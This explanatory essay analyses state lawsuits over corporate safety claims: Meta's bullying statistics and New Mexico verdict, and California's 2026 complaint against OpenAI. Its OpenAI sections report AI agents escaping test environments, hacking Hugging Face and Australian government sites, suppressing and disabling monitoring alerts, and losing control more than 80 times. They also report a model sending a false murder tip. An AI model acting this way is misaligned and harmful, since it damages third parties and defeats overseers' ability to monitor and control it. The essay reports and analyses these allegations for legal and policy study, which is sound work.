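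California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practices. Even to show that a practice was fraudulent, the state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. An executive's sincere belief in a safety claim is therefore no defence under this law, whereas SB 53, the state's AI law, excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

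Internal documents matter even in cases where intent is irrelevant, because often only the company has measured what it made claims about. A state can demand documents by subpoena before it sues. Once it has sued, each side must hand over relevant material and let the other question its witnesses under oath, a process called *discovery*. A company that expects a lawsuit also has to keep its records. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the July attack on Hugging Face. Requests for legal advice are normally privileged, meaning that the other side cannot see them, but the underlying facts are not, so emailing a test score to a lawyer doesn't make the score secret.

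### Two measures of bullying

Meta reports every quarter on how well it enforces its content rules. Its main measure is *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that were of material that broke the rules. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06%, or five to six views in every 10,000.

That same year, Meta surveyed Instagram users about bad experiences on the app. About 28% said they had seen bullying in the previous seven days, and about 8% said they had been bullied, according to a complaint that 33 states filed against Meta in federal court in October 2023. The share of users who had seen bullying was roughly 500 times the published share of views.

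Both figures could be accurate, because one counts views and the other counts people, who each see many posts a week. If every view had an independent 0.05% chance of showing bullying, someone who saw 660 posts in a week, fewer than 100 a day, would have a 28% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.9995⁶⁶⁰ ≈ 0.28). This calculation is rough because real bullying is concentrated among certain users and accounts, but it suggests that the difference in what was counted could explain much of the gap.

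The two measures also define bullying differently. Prevalence includes only content that Meta's reviewers would recognise as breaking its rules, and Meta acknowledged that its bullying figure left out cases it could identify only if the target reported them. If a girl's classmates all comment "nice shoes" under her photo, she may know they are mocking her, while a reviewer sees a compliment. She could mention it in a survey, but surveys depend on people's memories and their own idea of bullying, and users who have had a bad week may be more willing to respond.

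Prevalence is a sensible measure of whether moderators keep rule-breaking posts out of view, but a parent is more likely to want to know the chance that a child will encounter bullying in a given week. The survey comes much closer to measuring that. The published number wasn't false, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to estimate a child's risk. Meta answered that prevalence and surveys measure different things and that it acts on both. That is true, and it is a good reason to publish both.

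### Béjar's email and the later research

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, had returned as a consultant on Instagram users' well-being. On 5 October 2021, he emailed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and three other top executives about the gap between how the company measured harm and how users experienced it. He cited the survey and described unwanted sexual advances that his teenage daughter had received on Instagram. In November 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving such advances within a week.

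According to Béjar, Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied sympathetically and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, met with him, but Zuckerberg didn't answer. The finding had therefore reached the people who could act on it. Meta later said that surveys like this one had led to new features, including warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment. This is a fair reply to the charge that Meta did nothing, but it doesn't explain why the public reports gave only the smaller number.

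In September 2025, a group of current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of children's safety in virtual reality. They said the controls had tightened after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021. Lawyers had allegedly suggested that researchers involve counsel, so that legal privilege would cover the work, or describe their findings in vaguer terms. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, described an interview in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his little brother. According to Sattizahn, a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording.

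Meta called this a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy law can require a company to delete data about children under 13 if their parents have not consented to its collection. The number of studies is good evidence that research continued, but weak evidence about whether the lawyers let researchers ask the most awkward questions or write down the answers plainly.

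Attorney-client privilege may not protect such advice. In October 2025, a judge in the District of Columbia, which is also suing Meta, ruled that the company could not withhold certain communications in which lawyers had advised researchers studying harm to teenagers, because privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said that the discussions were routine and that no findings had been destroyed.

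### The New Mexico verdict

When New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, it had to avoid Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains in a briefing that the state deliberately sued Meta over the company's own conduct in "designing and maintaining its products", not as a publisher. Safety claims fit this approach well because they are the company's own words.

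New Mexico accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health. The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026 (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). The jurors found that the company had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience (Fortune, 2026). They also found that Meta had broken the law knowingly.

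KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 on each of two counts, one for misrepresenting safety and one for unconscionable practices, for each of 37,500 users. The resulting 75,000 violations brought the total to $375 million. The state had used the same method to ask for more than $2 billion, based on its figure of 207,800 monthly teenage users. The jurors didn't explain in court why they chose the smaller number. Newsday reports that one juror said afterwards that she thought each child was worth the maximum.

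Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal. Its spokesperson said the company works hard to keep people safe and is "clear about the challenges" of finding and removing harmful material. If Meta had been clear about them, it would have had a nearly complete defence to the first count, but the jury wasn't persuaded. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid tried the state's separate public nuisance claim against Meta without a jury. He issued his findings and judgment in August.

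New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that Meta's executives had "disregarded warnings from their own employees" and lied about what they knew (JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026)). The verdict supports his claim about misleading statements. It doesn't establish which executive ignored which warning, since the jurors could find that the company knowingly violated the law without deciding that. The verdict also isn't a ruling on the bullying statistics, which were a small part of the states' case against Meta.

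### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the two bodies that make up the company. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges all its facts "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff has grounds to believe but does not know first-hand. In its own suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleged the company's public statements on personal knowledge and everything else on information and belief. California uses the phrase even for OpenAI's public assurances, which anyone can look up.

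The state's case on deception sets those assurances against what it believes OpenAI knew.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What the state alleges OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped |
| It tested models in secure environments that they could not break out of | It went ahead despite evidence that these environments could not contain such capable models |
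| It ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight | It removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, and broke its own internal policies |

"Ignored or missed" covers two different failures. If staff saw the signs and managers overruled them, the assurance contradicted a dissenting finding. If nobody noticed the signs, the assurance was still wrong, but no one inside the company had evidence against it at the time. The state doesn't have to choose between the two for its deception claim, because California's law doesn't require intent. The distinction matters more to the state's description of OpenAI as a company whose culture puts growth ahead of safety.

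NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important. Two employees reportedly emailed executives to ask for better monitoring, and those emails would be obvious documents for California to seek in discovery. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

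One of the policies OpenAI allegedly broke may be its safety framework. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report, describes an allegation that the company never set up the continuous monitoring the framework called for. That allegation would be easier to prove than a charge of bad culture, because the court could compare a written commitment with OpenAI's records.

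### More than 80 losses of control

The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state received this admission directly, so this claim is better supported than its inferences about OpenAI's internal decisions.

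The number is still a poor measure of severity. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that fetched a forbidden web page and a swarm that broke into another company might each count as one case. In one of the incidents the state describes, agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Without a list of the incidents and the number of test runs, outsiders cannot tell whether control failed once in 100 runs or once in a million, or how often anyone was harmed.

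OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had not identified another incident as severe as Hugging Face. His reported replies don't dispute the figure of 80, but he denies that OpenAI stonewalled the investigation, saying it briefed the attorney general's office several times. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Headwaters Wire dates a subpoena to 30 September, less than seven weeks before the suit. That is little time to hand over everything about so many incidents, but enough to provide a list of them.

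Pusateri also objected that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have said that their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions given to the tested models. This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it is a weak defense against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests.

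Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). In one of the incidents they cite, officials in Philadelphia traced a false tip about an unsolved murder to an Anthropic model.

### The orders the state wants

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, alleging misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

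The second claim, for nuisance, fills a gap in the first, for deception. Deception law protects the audience for a company's safety statements, while nuisance law can protect people who never heard them. A teenager on Instagram used the product that Meta called safe, but Hugging Face did not have to be OpenAI's customer, or have read about its test environments, to be attacked by its agents. The eight suits that states filed against OpenAI on 14 October resemble the Meta case more closely because they concern risks to a product's own users. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes allegations that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design put children and other vulnerable users at risk.

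California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the misconduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. As in New Mexico, the total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each of a hypothetical million Californians who had received a misleading assurance, they would owe $5 billion.

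A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring and that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may not get that account if the parties settle before trial.

The case has barely begun. On the Sunday after filing it, Bonta repeated in a newsletter his allegation that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", but he added nothing to the court record (Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office has also invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. News coverage since then has not mentioned a formal answer from OpenAI in court.

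### Publish the finding or stop looking for it

A lawyer advising a company after these suits could reasonably recommend publishing more. If Meta had printed the survey result beside the smaller prevalence figure and explained the difference, the states would have struggled to call the prevalence figure misleading. A leak would not have contradicted OpenAI's assurances if the company had written that its test environments sometimes leaked.

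OpenAI's conduct since July gives this view some support. Pusateri answered the lawsuit by citing the reports on the attack and the company's new framework for misalignment reports, so OpenAI evidently considers them somewhat useful as a defence. But OpenAI began publishing when the attack was already public and several governments were asking questions. It might have published to reassure customers or Congress even with no risk of being sued.

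The same lawyer could equally advise the company to write less down. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, and a rival that had published none of them would have given the state less to quote. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited the company's October report that agents inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state also mentions that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps it argue that the attack was foreseeable.

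Meta's case is the stronger evidence for this second answer. If the employees who went to Congress are right, the company responded to the leak of its research by controlling what researchers could study and how they could describe it. Meta disputes that, and a leak brings bad publicity and political trouble as well as legal risk. Still, advice to involve lawyers so that privilege would apply makes sense only as preparation for a lawsuit or an official investigation.

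Ignorance helps a company a great deal in practice, because the state still has to show that a safety claim was misleading. In principle it shouldn't help much, since New Mexico's courts ask what the company would have learned with reasonable diligence, and California's law doesn't require knowledge at all. Without the 2021 survey, the states would have had no figure of 28% to compare with Meta's 0.05%. They could have commissioned their own survey, but it would have come later, and they could not have shown that Meta had the higher figure when it published the lower one.

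The penalties so far are also modest. Meta took in more than $160 billion in 2024, so $375 million is less than one day's revenue. The total could be far higher if every state used the same method.

On this evidence, liability for misleading claims has more effect on what companies write down than on whether they publish it. As under securities law, a company can also avoid the risk by claiming less. OpenAI could delete every sentence about secure test environments from its website and keep testing as before. A duty to run certain tests and publish the results would close off that option, but SB 53 only partly closes it off.
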